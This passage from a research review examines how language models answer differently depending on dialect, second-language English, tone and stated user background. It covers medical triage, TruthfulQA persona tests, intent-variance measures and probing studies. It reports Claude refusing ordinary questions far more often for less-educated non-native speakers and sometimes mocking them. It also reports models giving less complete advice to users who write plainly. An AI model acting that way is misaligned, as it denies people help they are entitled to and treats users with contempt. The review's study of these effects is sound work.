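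Painter and colleagues also trained models to write in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. People could usually recognise the Indian and Northern British results as dialect, but not the Australian ones. One training method rewarded the model mostly for the number of dialect features in its answer. It produced the most features, but a judge model rated its answers the least dialectal in all three varieties, and human judges never ranked it first. An answer can contain dialect features without sounding like dialect. One adapted model wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", which has a real feature of Indian English but otherwise sounds like any chatbot.

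### Writing in a second language

People writing in a second language may make spelling and grammar mistakes, have a smaller vocabulary, or organise a request less clearly. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Lost in Translation*. They cite an earlier comparison by Reusens and colleagues (2025), which found that models did worse with prompts from non-native speakers but did not show which features of the English were responsible.

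The researchers took real requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of skill, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). They set the level separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models as prompts. A judge model then rated the answers out of five. It was also given a good translation of the original request, so an answer to a misread request should have lost points.

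Each one-level improvement in a dimension was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Moving from the bottom to the top of one dimension would therefore add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. This is modest, but someone who is weak in several dimensions could lose more. The models mirrored weaker vocabulary and organisation in their answers, though they largely did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes. All the tasks involved writing, so people who use a chatbot because their English is limited may get weaker English back.

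Some of this effect may come from missing information rather than phrasing, because prompts with low content scores develop their ideas less fully and may leave out details the model needs. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, so some details may have been lost. The judge model's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's. The researchers tested only the first answer to each request. They argue that a poor first answer still wastes the user's time and effort, even if later messages correct it.

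*Lost in the Request* (2026), which examines agents that handle email, used a model rather than learners to write its imperfect English, and such imitations can be extreme. Its instructions tell the model to write like a fluent non-native speaker, and one of the examples is "the two addresses, what they are?" The instructions reject any message that keeps native word order and only drops an article or adds a typo, though many fluent learners write that way. A test built on these prompts could exaggerate the difficulty they face.

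Bilingual people also switch languages within a message, which linguists call code-switching. Someone might write "free up space pero no borres las fotos", where the Spanish means "but don't delete the photos". A model that acted only on the English half could delete the photos. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens removed prompts that mixed languages, so their results don't show how well models handle them.

### The work of rephrasing

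For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university about their use of chatbots and counted how many mentioned each kind of experience.

| | English as a foreign language (15 students) | Native English speakers (21 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The model misinterpreted a request | 12 | 19 |
| Rephrased the prompt and tried again | 15 | 17 |
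| Gave up using the model for some tasks because of the trouble | 6 | 16 |
| Justified using it as a way to offset a language disadvantage | 9 | 0 |

The students who spoke English as a foreign language were no more likely to mention being misinterpreted. But all of them rephrased, and far fewer gave up on using the model for a task, perhaps because they had fewer alternatives. One said, "there's no writing tutor for me". The groups are small, and the counts depend on what came up in conversation, so they cannot show how often each problem occurs.

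People sometimes have to rephrase a request for reasons unrelated to language. One student, a non-native speaker, asked for a recipe using only the ingredients at home, and the model suggested extra groceries three times in a row. The student learned to be more specific, but a native speaker could easily have had the same trouble.

The nine students who mentioned a language disadvantage were thinking mostly of their own writing, such as papers and important emails. One of them, from Burma, argued that scholars should be able to write "in our own culture, in our own style" and have ChatGPT make the result understandable to a global audience.

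### Translating everything into standard English

As a simple remedy, Lin and colleagues told the models to rephrase the ReDial questions in standard English before answering. Accuracy generally improved, but it was still lower on the AAE questions than on the standard English questions without rephrasing. Rephrasing also made the outputs longer and therefore more expensive.

A model that first translates a request into standard English still has to understand the dialect, because if it misreads the request, it will also mistranslate it. If it changes "My phone be dying at noon" to "My phone is dying at noon", it will start looking for the cause without knowing that this happens regularly. The owner may never see the translation and so can't correct it.

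*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues against translating AAE input because doing so erases the dialect without reducing the bias against it. The paper cites research by Basoah and colleagues (2025) in which Black users found it hurtful when writing tools corrected their AAE.

The strength of this objection depends on where the translation ends up. A model can privately restate "Don't delete no pictures" as "Don't delete any pictures" before acting without taking away the user's voice, but it does take that voice away if it standardises the user's text to a cousin, unless the user asked for that, as the student from Burma would. A system could keep the original request beside any internal translation, and change people's own writing only when they ask.

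## When tone or hints about the writer change the answer

A model can understand a request and still answer it differently because of who seems to be asking. Hedging, strong feeling, misspellings and a remark about leaving school at sixteen are clues about the writer. People use such clues too, and often should. A good pharmacist explains a medicine differently to a nurse and to a worried parent, but tells both about the same risks.

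### Style and substance

Suppose the technician and the retired woman both ask how to take old photos off an iPhone that syncs with iCloud, Apple's online storage. The model might give him one line and walk her through each tap, which only changes the style. But deleting a synced photo from the phone also deletes it from iCloud, and both need to know that. If only the technician gets the warning, the substance has changed. A rough test is whether both readers get the same facts, warnings and options.

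Details about the writer should sometimes change the substance of an answer. A question about a medicine, for example, may have a different answer for a child than for an adult. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test for this by removing the personal detail and asking whether the information needed for the answer changes. If it doesn't, the detail should affect at most how the answer is presented.

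According to *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT and Claude models both explained medical diagnoses in simpler language to patients described as having less education. For patients with a high school education or less, Claude wrote at about a US seventh-grade level.

Simplified answers can lose content, though. *RephQA* (2025) tested ways to make models' answers to public health questions easier to read. Some training methods succeeded, but they often made the answers less accurate, and in two worked examples the simpler text left out key facts.

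### A triage test with physicians for comparison

Medical triage, which means deciding what kind of care someone needs and how soon, is a good place to look for changes in the substance of an answer, because the facts of the case should settle the advice however the patient writes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases. The cases came from a medical forum on Reddit, a set of cancer cases generated by GPT-4, medical exam questions, and written cases in dermatology and primary care.

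For each scenario, a physician or model answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage at home, should see a clinician in person, and needs a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians provided 7,356 annotations, and five models gave 226,191 responses. Each scenario that physicians reviewed had three readers, and no physician saw more than one version of the same case. The majority answer on the original version counted as correct for every version.

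GPT-4o rewrote the cases in up to four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, made the tone more "colorful" (slightly more emotional or colloquial), or made the patient sound less certain. The two tone rewrites covered only the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages. Some edits were as small as changing "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?"

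| | Accuracy on original cases | Change after gender rewrites (points) | Change where physicians' majority advice stayed the same (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −15.0 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.3 | −1.3 |

The last column averages all four kinds of rewrite.

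GPT-4o's baseline score doesn't mean it gave better advice than the physicians. The physicians' score is the share of their individual answers that matched the majority answer of the three. When they split two to one, they score 67 percent on that question, so their average of 90.5 percent means they disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions.

The colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than any other change did, by 10.11 points, and lowered Qwen's by 15.91. The physicians also did worse on these versions, averaging 83.6 percent, about 5 points below their 88 to 90 percent on the originals from the same two sources. Some of that loss is an artefact, because a physician's answer helped decide which answer was correct only for the original cases.

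Plain accuracy can also hide failures, because most of the patients needed the same advice. On these questions, always giving the more common answer would score about 84 to 86 percent. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of true "yes" cases answered yes + share of true "no" cases answered no) / 2

When judging whether a patient needed a visit, GPT-4o scored 0.953 on the original cases and 0.736 on the colourful versions, while physicians scored 0.925 and 0.838. Always giving the same answer would score 0.5. These figures overstate the effect of tone on both GPT-4o and the physicians, because they compare all the original cases with rewrites from only the two harder sources.

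Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. But the models erred in both directions. In one message, a patient had stomach pain after a lunch that was "somewhat spicy", and all five models said no test was needed. When the lunch became "possibly spicy" and the symptoms more tentative, all five said a test was needed. In another message, a patient under treatment reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. When this became "some difficulty" and the patient asked whether it was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test. The physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions of each message.

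### Why the unchanged cases matter

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts. If the physicians also change their advice, the model may have been right to change its own. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. This removed 9 to 27 percent of the cases, depending on the question and the rewrite.

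On the remaining cases, GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across the four rewrites, and Qwen lost 13.0. Some losses from tone alone were larger. When the patient sounded uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 96.0 to 86.6 percent. Obvious changes in the medical facts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' errors.

The physicians' change of +0.8 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose cases in which the physicians' majority had not moved. The physicians therefore had to score either 67 or 100 percent on both versions of every question, while the selection put no such limit on the models' scores. The subset can show that models change their advice when physicians as a group don't, but not how much steadier an individual physician is.

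An unchanged majority answer doesn't prove that two versions mean the same thing medically, as the researchers acknowledge. "Some difficulty swallowing" may be milder than "difficulty swallowing". A physician could find the milder wording slightly less worrying and still recommend a visit, and a yes-or-no answer wouldn't record that difference.

The gender results suggest another explanation, which is that these models may be unstable whenever the text changes, rather than less accurate for one kind of patient. Swapping or removing gender mostly means changing a few pronouns and nouns, and the researchers had already excluded cases that mentioned things like pregnancy or prostate cancer. DeepSeek still lost 15 points and Qwen about 10. Most models showed no significant accuracy gap between patients originally described as female and those originally described as male, though MedGemma was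 less accurate for female patients on whether they needed a visit. A neutral paraphrase would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

Generated rewrites also can't show how anxious patients write. A frightened person may leave out a symptom, mention it last or describe it three times, but GPT-4o's instructions allowed only a word or two of extra emphasis or hedging per sentence. All five models are well behind the current ones, so the drops may be larger or smaller in today's assistants.

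The benchmark grew out of an earlier dataset of 800 clinical texts. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four older models with 36 medical students and also found the models more sensitive to gender and tone. The students were more sensitive to whether a case had been rewritten by AI, and recommended less care when they read an AI-generated summary or conversation instead of the original.

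Emotion matters much less in some other tests. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that putting a fixed emotional statement before a benchmark question usually changed average accuracy only slightly. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), the change was under 2 percent for every emotion tested. This may be because an angry remark before a science question doesn't affect the right answer. In a message to a doctor, words like "maybe" and "really" help describe the patient's symptom, so a model has some reason to consider them.

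### Telling the model who you are

Some experiments state the writer's background openly instead of hinting at it. The best-known, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The peer-reviewed version came out in March 2026, but the models are still those of 2024.

The researchers put a short biography of the person asking before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 were science exam questions. The biographies varied the person's education, command of English and country. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without a biography.

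On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for people with less education and for non-native speakers. On science questions, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's losses were too small to be statistically significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for people who had both less education and weaker English.

Country mattered less when the biographies described highly educated people. GPT-4 and Llama were about equally accurate whether the person came from the United States, Iran or China, but Claude did worse for the Iranian biographies. When the biographies described people with little education, the drops in accuracy were larger and affected all three models, though not on every set of questions.

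Claude refused to answer almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker, compared with 3.61 percent without a biography. The other two models refused no more often than usual. In one refusal, Claude said that a question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and judged about 44 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending or mocking. Some imitated broken English.

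Claude often answered the same question correctly when the biography was different, so it hadn't failed to understand the question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to withhold answers that seemed to risk misleading someone. They also suspect that human raters sometimes rewarded answers that matched the raters' own misconceptions. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

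People rarely introduce themselves this way before asking about science, and the researchers admit that some of the generated biographies were caricatures. But an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have stored a similar description of the user. The experiment is therefore more relevant to memory features than to how someone phrases a single request.

### What newer models do

Outright refusal seems to have become less common. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical questions in nine languages and found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The questions didn't state the writer's background, so the study doesn't repeat the 2024 experiment, but a model that almost never refuses has less room to refuse one group more than another.

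Smaller differences in accuracy remain, at least in open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues told three of them that the user belonged to one of 18 groups, such as teenagers, senior citizens, people with a PhD or unemployed people. They measured the spread of scores with

PB = (|s₁ − s̄| + |s₂ − s̄| + … + |sₙ − s̄|) / n,

where *s₁* to *sₙ* are the scores for each of the *n* groups and *s̄* is their average. If three groups scored 80, 82 and 84 percent, PB would be (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 1.3 points. On TruthfulQA, the three models' values ranged from 0.9 to 1.5 points. The largest value on any test was 4.5, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on a set of hard general-knowledge questions.

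They also used a probe to check whether one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, still encoded the facts. The probe could tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations 86 to 87 percent of the time, whichever group the prompt named, but the accuracy of the model's answers differed by up to 3.8 points between groups. So the stated identity seems to have affected which answer the model gave more than what it encoded.

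Their remedy is to delete irrelevant personal details, answer the neutral question, then adjust only the answer's style and check that its meaning hasn't changed. Deleting the details reduced the spread between groups by an average of 77 percent. Some reduction was inevitable, since prompts that differ only in those details become almost identical without them. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity worked less reliably, and it increased the spread on a test of harmful requests.

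Deleting a sentence about someone's education leaves the clues in their writing, and a model may respond quite differently to those clues than to the stated fact. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identities with dialect in two small open models. The models refused more often when a user was described as Black, but not when the instruction was in African American English. Only the instruction was in dialect, and its wording ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") is a rather crude imitation of African American English. Still, findings about stated identity clearly can't be assumed to apply to writing style.

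### Guessing from the way someone writes

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether subtler clues about the writer in real conversations change a model's answers. The researchers used 8,011 chats by 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed each chat before the same set of new questions and compared the answers that two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave to different groups. Because the new questions were worded identically, any differences came from the earlier conversation.

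In some subject areas, more than half the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. Both models were less likely to tell older people to see a doctor about the same symptoms, although a doctor had checked that age and other characteristics shouldn't affect the advice. They also recommended slightly lower starting salaries to older people. Across gender and ethnic groups, the largest average salary difference was just over $400.

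The share of affected questions probably overstates the problem. For the medical and legal topics, Kearney and colleagues deliberately chose questions the models were unsure about, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. Style also may not have caused the changes, because some people may have mentioned their age or ethnicity, and different groups may have talked about different things.

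Models can also guess wrong about who is writing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to match three short texts to their three authors. One young person had written formally, and most of the models confidently attributed that text to someone else. This is a single example chosen to be difficult, but it shows how a model that adjusts its answer to a supposed reader could give a teenager who writes formally an explanation meant for an adult specialist.

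### When simple prompts get simple answers

The broadest evidence that answers follow the wording of prompts comes from Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report. Claude estimated how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the prompts and the answers in a million conversations from November 2025. When Anthropic averaged these estimates by place, the correlation between prompts and answers was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages lay exactly on a straight line.

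Anthropic summarises this as "How humans prompt is how Claude responds" and suggests that people who write sophisticated prompts get more out of Claude. But a correlation between places doesn't show what would happen if one person rephrased a request. Everyday requests and Claude's answers to them both needed about 9 years of schooling, while software requests and answers both needed about 13.8. Suppose Claude answered every everyday question at the first level and every software question at the second, however anyone phrased them. In a country where a share *s* of conversations was about software, both averages would be

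9 + 4.8*s*.

The correlation between countries would then be a perfect 1, even though rephrasing a request would make no difference at all.

Averaging also hides most of the variation between individuals, so country averages for prompts and answers can correlate closely even if many people get answers much simpler or more complicated than their prompts. This kind of comparison can mislead in other ways. In the same Anthropic report, countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, but US states with more sophisticated prompts had higher ones, and the state pattern disappeared after adjusting for income, type of use and other factors. Claude also made both schooling estimates, so any tendency to rate a whole conversation as simple or advanced would raise the correlation.

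Other evidence does suggest that phrasing itself affects the answer. For example, Zhou and colleagues found weaker vocabulary in answers to requests written in weaker English.

A simpler answer can be helpful, since someone who writes plainly may well want one, but it is a problem if the answer also contains less information. Measuring reading level doesn't show whether it does. The gap need not always disadvantage people of lower social status, whose prompts in the earlier survey were longer and slightly more concrete than other people's.

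### Whether the simpler answer leaves things out

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, looked directly for missing content. They wrote 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk medical questions, in English and Chinese. Some versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same thing in looser, less technical language. Separately, they varied the tone between formal and colloquial. The five models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much newer than those in the triage benchmark.

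The models answered nearly every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But answers to the less technical questions were slightly less complete and gave slightly less concrete guidance on what to do next. GPT-5.4 mini scored how much important information each answer left out, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Less technical wording made the score worse for all five models, by an average of 0.117 points, which is equivalent to about one answer in nine scoring a full point worse.

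A colloquial tone by itself made almost no difference to how much the answers left out. Less technical and less structured wording made them leave out more, so the teenager may be less affected than the retired woman. Mentioning an official guideline in an English question, which one might expect to prompt a fuller answer, also made the answers leave out more, by about as much as the less technical wording did.

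Whether this counts as worse help depends partly on the scoring, because the judge used the same checklist of required content for both versions of a question. One of the original questions asks about the "osteoclast activation mechanism" in osteoporosis after menopause. Someone who just asks why bones get weaker at that age may be better served by an answer that leaves out osteoclasts (the cells that break down bone). But both people need advice on when to see a doctor. The less technical questions also got less concrete guidance on next steps, so some of the missing content was probably advice that both people need.

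Xu and colleagues don't claim that the missing information harmed anyone, and they didn't test whether readers understood the answers or made good decisions. Their study involved no patients, whereas Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of medical advice with members of the public.

One attempted fix was to tell the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the language. The scores for missing information improved by about 8 percent for Claude and 6 percent for Qwen, barely changed for GPT-5.4, and got slightly worse for DeepSeek. These averages cover all the questions, so they don't show whether the gap between technical and plain wording narrowed. Users can also ask for more detail, but that is hardest for people who don't know what the first answer left out.

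## Recognising an intent and acting on it

If the technician and the retired woman get different answers, the model may be responding to a difference in what they want, or only to a difference in how they write. Kunievsky and Evans, who define comprehension as giving the same answers to the same intent, also devised a way to measure how much each difference affects the answers.

### Three reasons an answer can change

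They divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares. Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share that comes from differences in what people are asking for. Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share that comes from different phrasings of the same request. The rest is residual uncertainty (MU, for "model uncertainty"), which is the variation that remains when the model gets exactly the same text again and again. The shares add up to one:

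IS + AS + MU = 1

A model that comprehends intent should have a high IS and an AS near zero. The right amount of residual uncertainty depends on the request. There should be none for "What is 1+1?" and plenty for "Tell me a random joke."

Suppose people ask a model how many minutes it takes to back up a phone's photos or its videos. Each question is phrased two ways, and the model answers each phrasing twice.

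| Intent | Phrasing | Answers (minutes) | Average for phrasing | Average for intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | A | 8, 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Photos | B | 14, 22 | 18 | 15 |
| Videos | C | 18, 26 | 22 | 25 |
| Videos | D | 24, 32 | 28 | 25 |

The overall average is 20 minutes. Each intent's average is 5 minutes away from that, each phrasing's average is 3 minutes away from its intent's average, and each answer is 4 minutes away from its phrasing's average. Variance is the average squared distance, so the three parts are 25, 9 and 16, which add up to 50. Dividing each part by 50 gives IS = 0.50, AS = 0.18 and MU = 0.32. Someone who asks about photos with phrasing B gets an estimate 6 minutes longer, on average, than someone who asks the same thing with phrasing A.

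Kunievsky and Evans used a statistical model for real data instead of this simple arithmetic, because the average of a few random answers is itself partly random. That randomness would make intent and phrasing look more influential than they are.

### Results by model size

GPT-4.1 wrote 24 questions in each of five areas, including transport and personal finance, and 12 variants of each with different intents. All the questions ask for rough numerical estimates, because a question with one obvious answer may produce no variation to divide up. To vary the phrasing, GPT-4.1 translated each question through two other languages and back into English, and the researchers kept the ten most varied results. Five open models then gave about 1.77 million answers.

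Intent accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the two small LLaMA models, which have 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It accounted for about 50 percent in the three larger models. The improvement levelled off quickly, since a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as a LLaMA model with 70 billion.

The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. The small ones gave such scattered answers that neither intent nor phrasing had much influence. When LLaMA 3B estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, 93 percent of the variation was residual. Phrasing accounted for 69 percent of the variation when Gemma 27B estimated how many hours a month a city's social planners spend coordinating events. Some phrasings produced estimates of around 40 hours, while others mostly produced estimates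 above 100.

These shares depend partly on the questions. The bicycle question's variants included "weekdays" and "schooldays", which should have nearly the same answer, so even a well-informed model would score lower on intent sensitivity for that question. The size of the phrasing effect is also uncertain. Averaged over the five models, it is 16 percent in one of the researchers' robustness checks and 27 percent in another, although both appear to include the same standard statistical model. Some of the effect probably reflects real changes in meaning, since two people checked 200 of the rewordings and judged that 95 and 91 percent, respectively, had kept the original intent.

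In a further test, the same models decided whether a bank should approve loans. When the researchers reworded the bank's instructions but left the applicants' details alone, LLaMA 70B's decisions varied noticeably. An applicant could therefore be turned down because of how someone at the bank had phrased the policy.

### Wording and correctness in newer models

Kunievsky and Evans measured consistency, not correctness, in models from 2024 and 2025. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on several wordings of the same benchmark questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new wordings, some in a particular style such as casual or polite, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged.

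The median model answered 37 percent of the MMLU exam questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The figure was 55 percent on TruthfulQA, and 20 to 24 percent on two maths tests and a test of using software tools. These figures differ from error rates because a question counts even if only one of its wordings fails, but not if every wording fails.

Random variation explains only part of this. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. Qwen3 8B's answers on TruthfulQA, for example, differed in this way 17.2 percent of the time when the wording changed and 6.6 percent when it did not.

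Small failure rates add up when many people ask the same thing. If a model answers a question correctly for a share *A* of wordings, the chance that *k* people with independently chosen wordings all get a correct answer is

*A*ᵏ.

With *A* = 0.9 and five people, that is about 0.59.

Reasoning before answering helped in some tests and hurt in others. When Faghih and colleagues switched it on in six Qwen3 models, the share of school maths questions they answered correctly in every wording rose. On MMLU, that share fell by 10.9 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 3.0.

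In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 46 models ten related prompts for each of 541 tasks with checkable requirements, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-5 met the requirements in 95.9 percent of the original tasks but handled all ten related prompts in only about 78 percent. This much-cited kind of result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that succeeded independently on 97.6 percent of prompts would handle all ten only about 78 percent of the time. Some of the related prompts also changed the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

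### Reading the intent inside the model

When rewording a request changes the answer, the model may have misread one version, or recognised the same intent in both and acted on it in only one. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used probes and activation steering to distinguish these cases.

In Kwon's messages, a person shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. One message begins by saying the writer is proud of it, and another asks the reader to be blunt about its flaws. Both end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon combined 60 objects with eight phrasings of each wish and gave the messages to six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

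The probe read the models' activations at the end of the message, just before the reply. Because the endings are identical, any difference there must be carried forward from the opening. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. At the best layer, the probe identified the wish essentially every time in all six models. A classifier that used only the words in the message got 46 to 48 percent right, which is no better than guessing.

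The models were much less consistent in acting on the intent. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the object without offering feedback.

| Wish for recognition honoured | Normally | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 96% |

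The first three models improved clearly. The other three had little room to improve, and their gains are within the margin of error.

Kwon took the steering direction from the weights of a classifier, similar to the probe, that separates the two wishes. The simpler method of averaging differences, which worked for steering models towards African American English, failed here. In Qwen2.5 3B, steering worked at layer 28 but had almost no effect at layer 24, even though the probe could already identify the wish perfectly there. This fits the idea that the model recognises the wish first and uses it later, or fails to use it. But Kwon notes that the same order is common for information that models do act on.

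### What the controls rule out

A probe can find patterns by chance, so Kwon also trained it on messages with shuffled labels. With those labels, its accuracy in Qwen2.5 3B never rose above 61 percent at the layers reported. A more serious worry was that the probe might have detected explicit requests rather than the wish for criticism, since only the people who wanted criticism had made one. Kwon therefore wrote versions in which both groups made an explicit request, such as "please just celebrate this with me". The probe still got about 90 to 100 percent right in four models, compared with 69 percent for the word-based classifier.

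Kwon also steered two of the models in 48 random directions, and none changed their behaviour as much as the learned direction. Three people, including Kwon, judged 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. By majority vote, the model honoured 71 percent of wishes for recognition without steering and 100 percent with it.

In a harder test, the messages only implied the wish. Mentioning a birthday present for the writer's mother suggested a wish for recognition, and mentioning an item for a portfolio suggested a wish for criticism. The probe was right 87 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the word-based classifier. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from sensitivity to mood, since a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. When Kwon trained the probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy fell to between 63 and 83 percent,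 still better than guessing.

Two of the models also have base versions, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, and the probe was 99 percent accurate on both base versions. Pretraining alone apparently teaches a model to distinguish these wishes, so the habit of offering feedback to everyone may come from post-training. Testing how the base versions reply would help to settle that, but Kwon didn't do this.

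### How far the result goes

Steering towards recognition also made the models less likely to give feedback to people who had asked for criticism. The two smaller Qwen models gave it 77 and 80 percent of the time without steering, but 7 and 12 percent of the time with it. Llama's rate fell from 68 to 42 percent. Kwon argues that the steering direction carries the person's intent, and shows that it is nearly unrelated to a separate direction for offering feedback. Kwon may be right about what happens inside the model, but that doesn't help someone who asks for blunt criticism and receives congratulations.

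An ordinary instruction worked almost as well as steering. When Kwon told Qwen2.5 3B explicitly what the person wanted, the model followed 93 percent of the wishes. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45 percent, from 65 percent without it, perhaps because the model interpreted it as encouragement to help.

The steering result depends heavily on one pair of wishes. Kwon found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 3B with people who wanted either to vent or to solve a problem, but the wording of those messages made them easier to tell apart. With a third pair, in which people implied that they wanted support or practical help, the probe was right 71 to 86 percent of the time and steering did no better than random directions. Kwon worked alone and wrote the test messages, and the models are small by current standards. The failures are also mild, since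 a reply that warmly congratulates the person and then offers a few tips counts as a failure.

Related mistakes also appear when more models are tested. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 scenarios and themselves scored the replies of 18 models. When a distressed person wanted only support, up to 41.9 percent of replies offered unrequested problem-solving. In other scenarios the person needed practical help, such as someone with two months of savings who had just lost a job and asked what to do first. Between 0 and 37.7 percent of replies to these, depending on the model, offered reassurance instead of substance.

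Some models that almost never withheld practical help from people who wanted it often gave it to people who didn't. These models may simply give practical help to everyone, without recognising who wants it. Training can change such habits. In scenarios that called for both sympathy and practical help, a version of the open model OLMo-2 left out the practical help 52.3 percent of the time after learning from example answers, and 13.8 percent after further training on which of two answers was better. Ariel and Laban didn't look inside the models, so they can't tell whether a model misread what someone wanted or recognised it and failed to act on it.

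Steering has been less successful where mistakes are more dangerous. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard. A probe ranked a hazardous message above a harmless one 98.2 percent of the time, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards in its replies. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously flagged.

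About half of those 79 misses were apparently correct replies that Basu and colleagues' keyword search failed to recognise. The search overlooked advice such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", and a better one raised the measured share of hazards the model caught from 45 to 73 percent. The gap between what the probe can detect and what the model does is therefore smaller, but there is still no dependable way to close it by steering.

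### How people write to chatbots and to other people

Developers often train customer-service models on old conversations between customers and human agents. These models could misread customers if people write differently to a chatbot. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages to human agents with messages to chatbots, using real customer conversations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

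Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher on politeness, 5.3 percent higher on grammar and 1.4 percent higher on variety of vocabulary than messages to the chatbot. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Customers seem to have left out some courtesies with the chatbot, but not the information it needed. Zhang and Yu also describe the chatbot messages as shorter, but length was not one of the six qualities scored. The study was not an experiment, so the customers who reached a human may have had different problems from those who reached the chatbot.

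The researchers then trained Mistral 7B to sort customers' opening messages into a fixed list of intents. The training data were 13,000 messages to human agents, which Claude also rewrote in a minimal style and an enriched style. In the paper's example, the minimal version of a request for help with a trip is "paris next month. flights hotels?", while the enriched version is more formal and ends with thanks. They tested the model on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

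| Change | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on the original messages and both rewritten sets | +2.9% |
| Train only on the enriched set | −1.8% |
| Train only on the minimal set | −2.6% |
| Train on the originals, but rewrite chatbot messages before sorting them | −1.9% |

Zhang and Yu conclude that models benefit from seeing varied styles. That is plausible, but the combined set was also three times as large as the others, and Zhang and Yu did not test a single-style set of that size. The minimal set may have done badly because its style was exaggerated. Its grammar scores were 15.8 percent below those of the originals, about three times the real difference between messages to chatbots and messages to people. The gain from the combined set was also modest. A relative rise of 2.9 percent would take a model from 80 percent accuracy to 82.3 percent.

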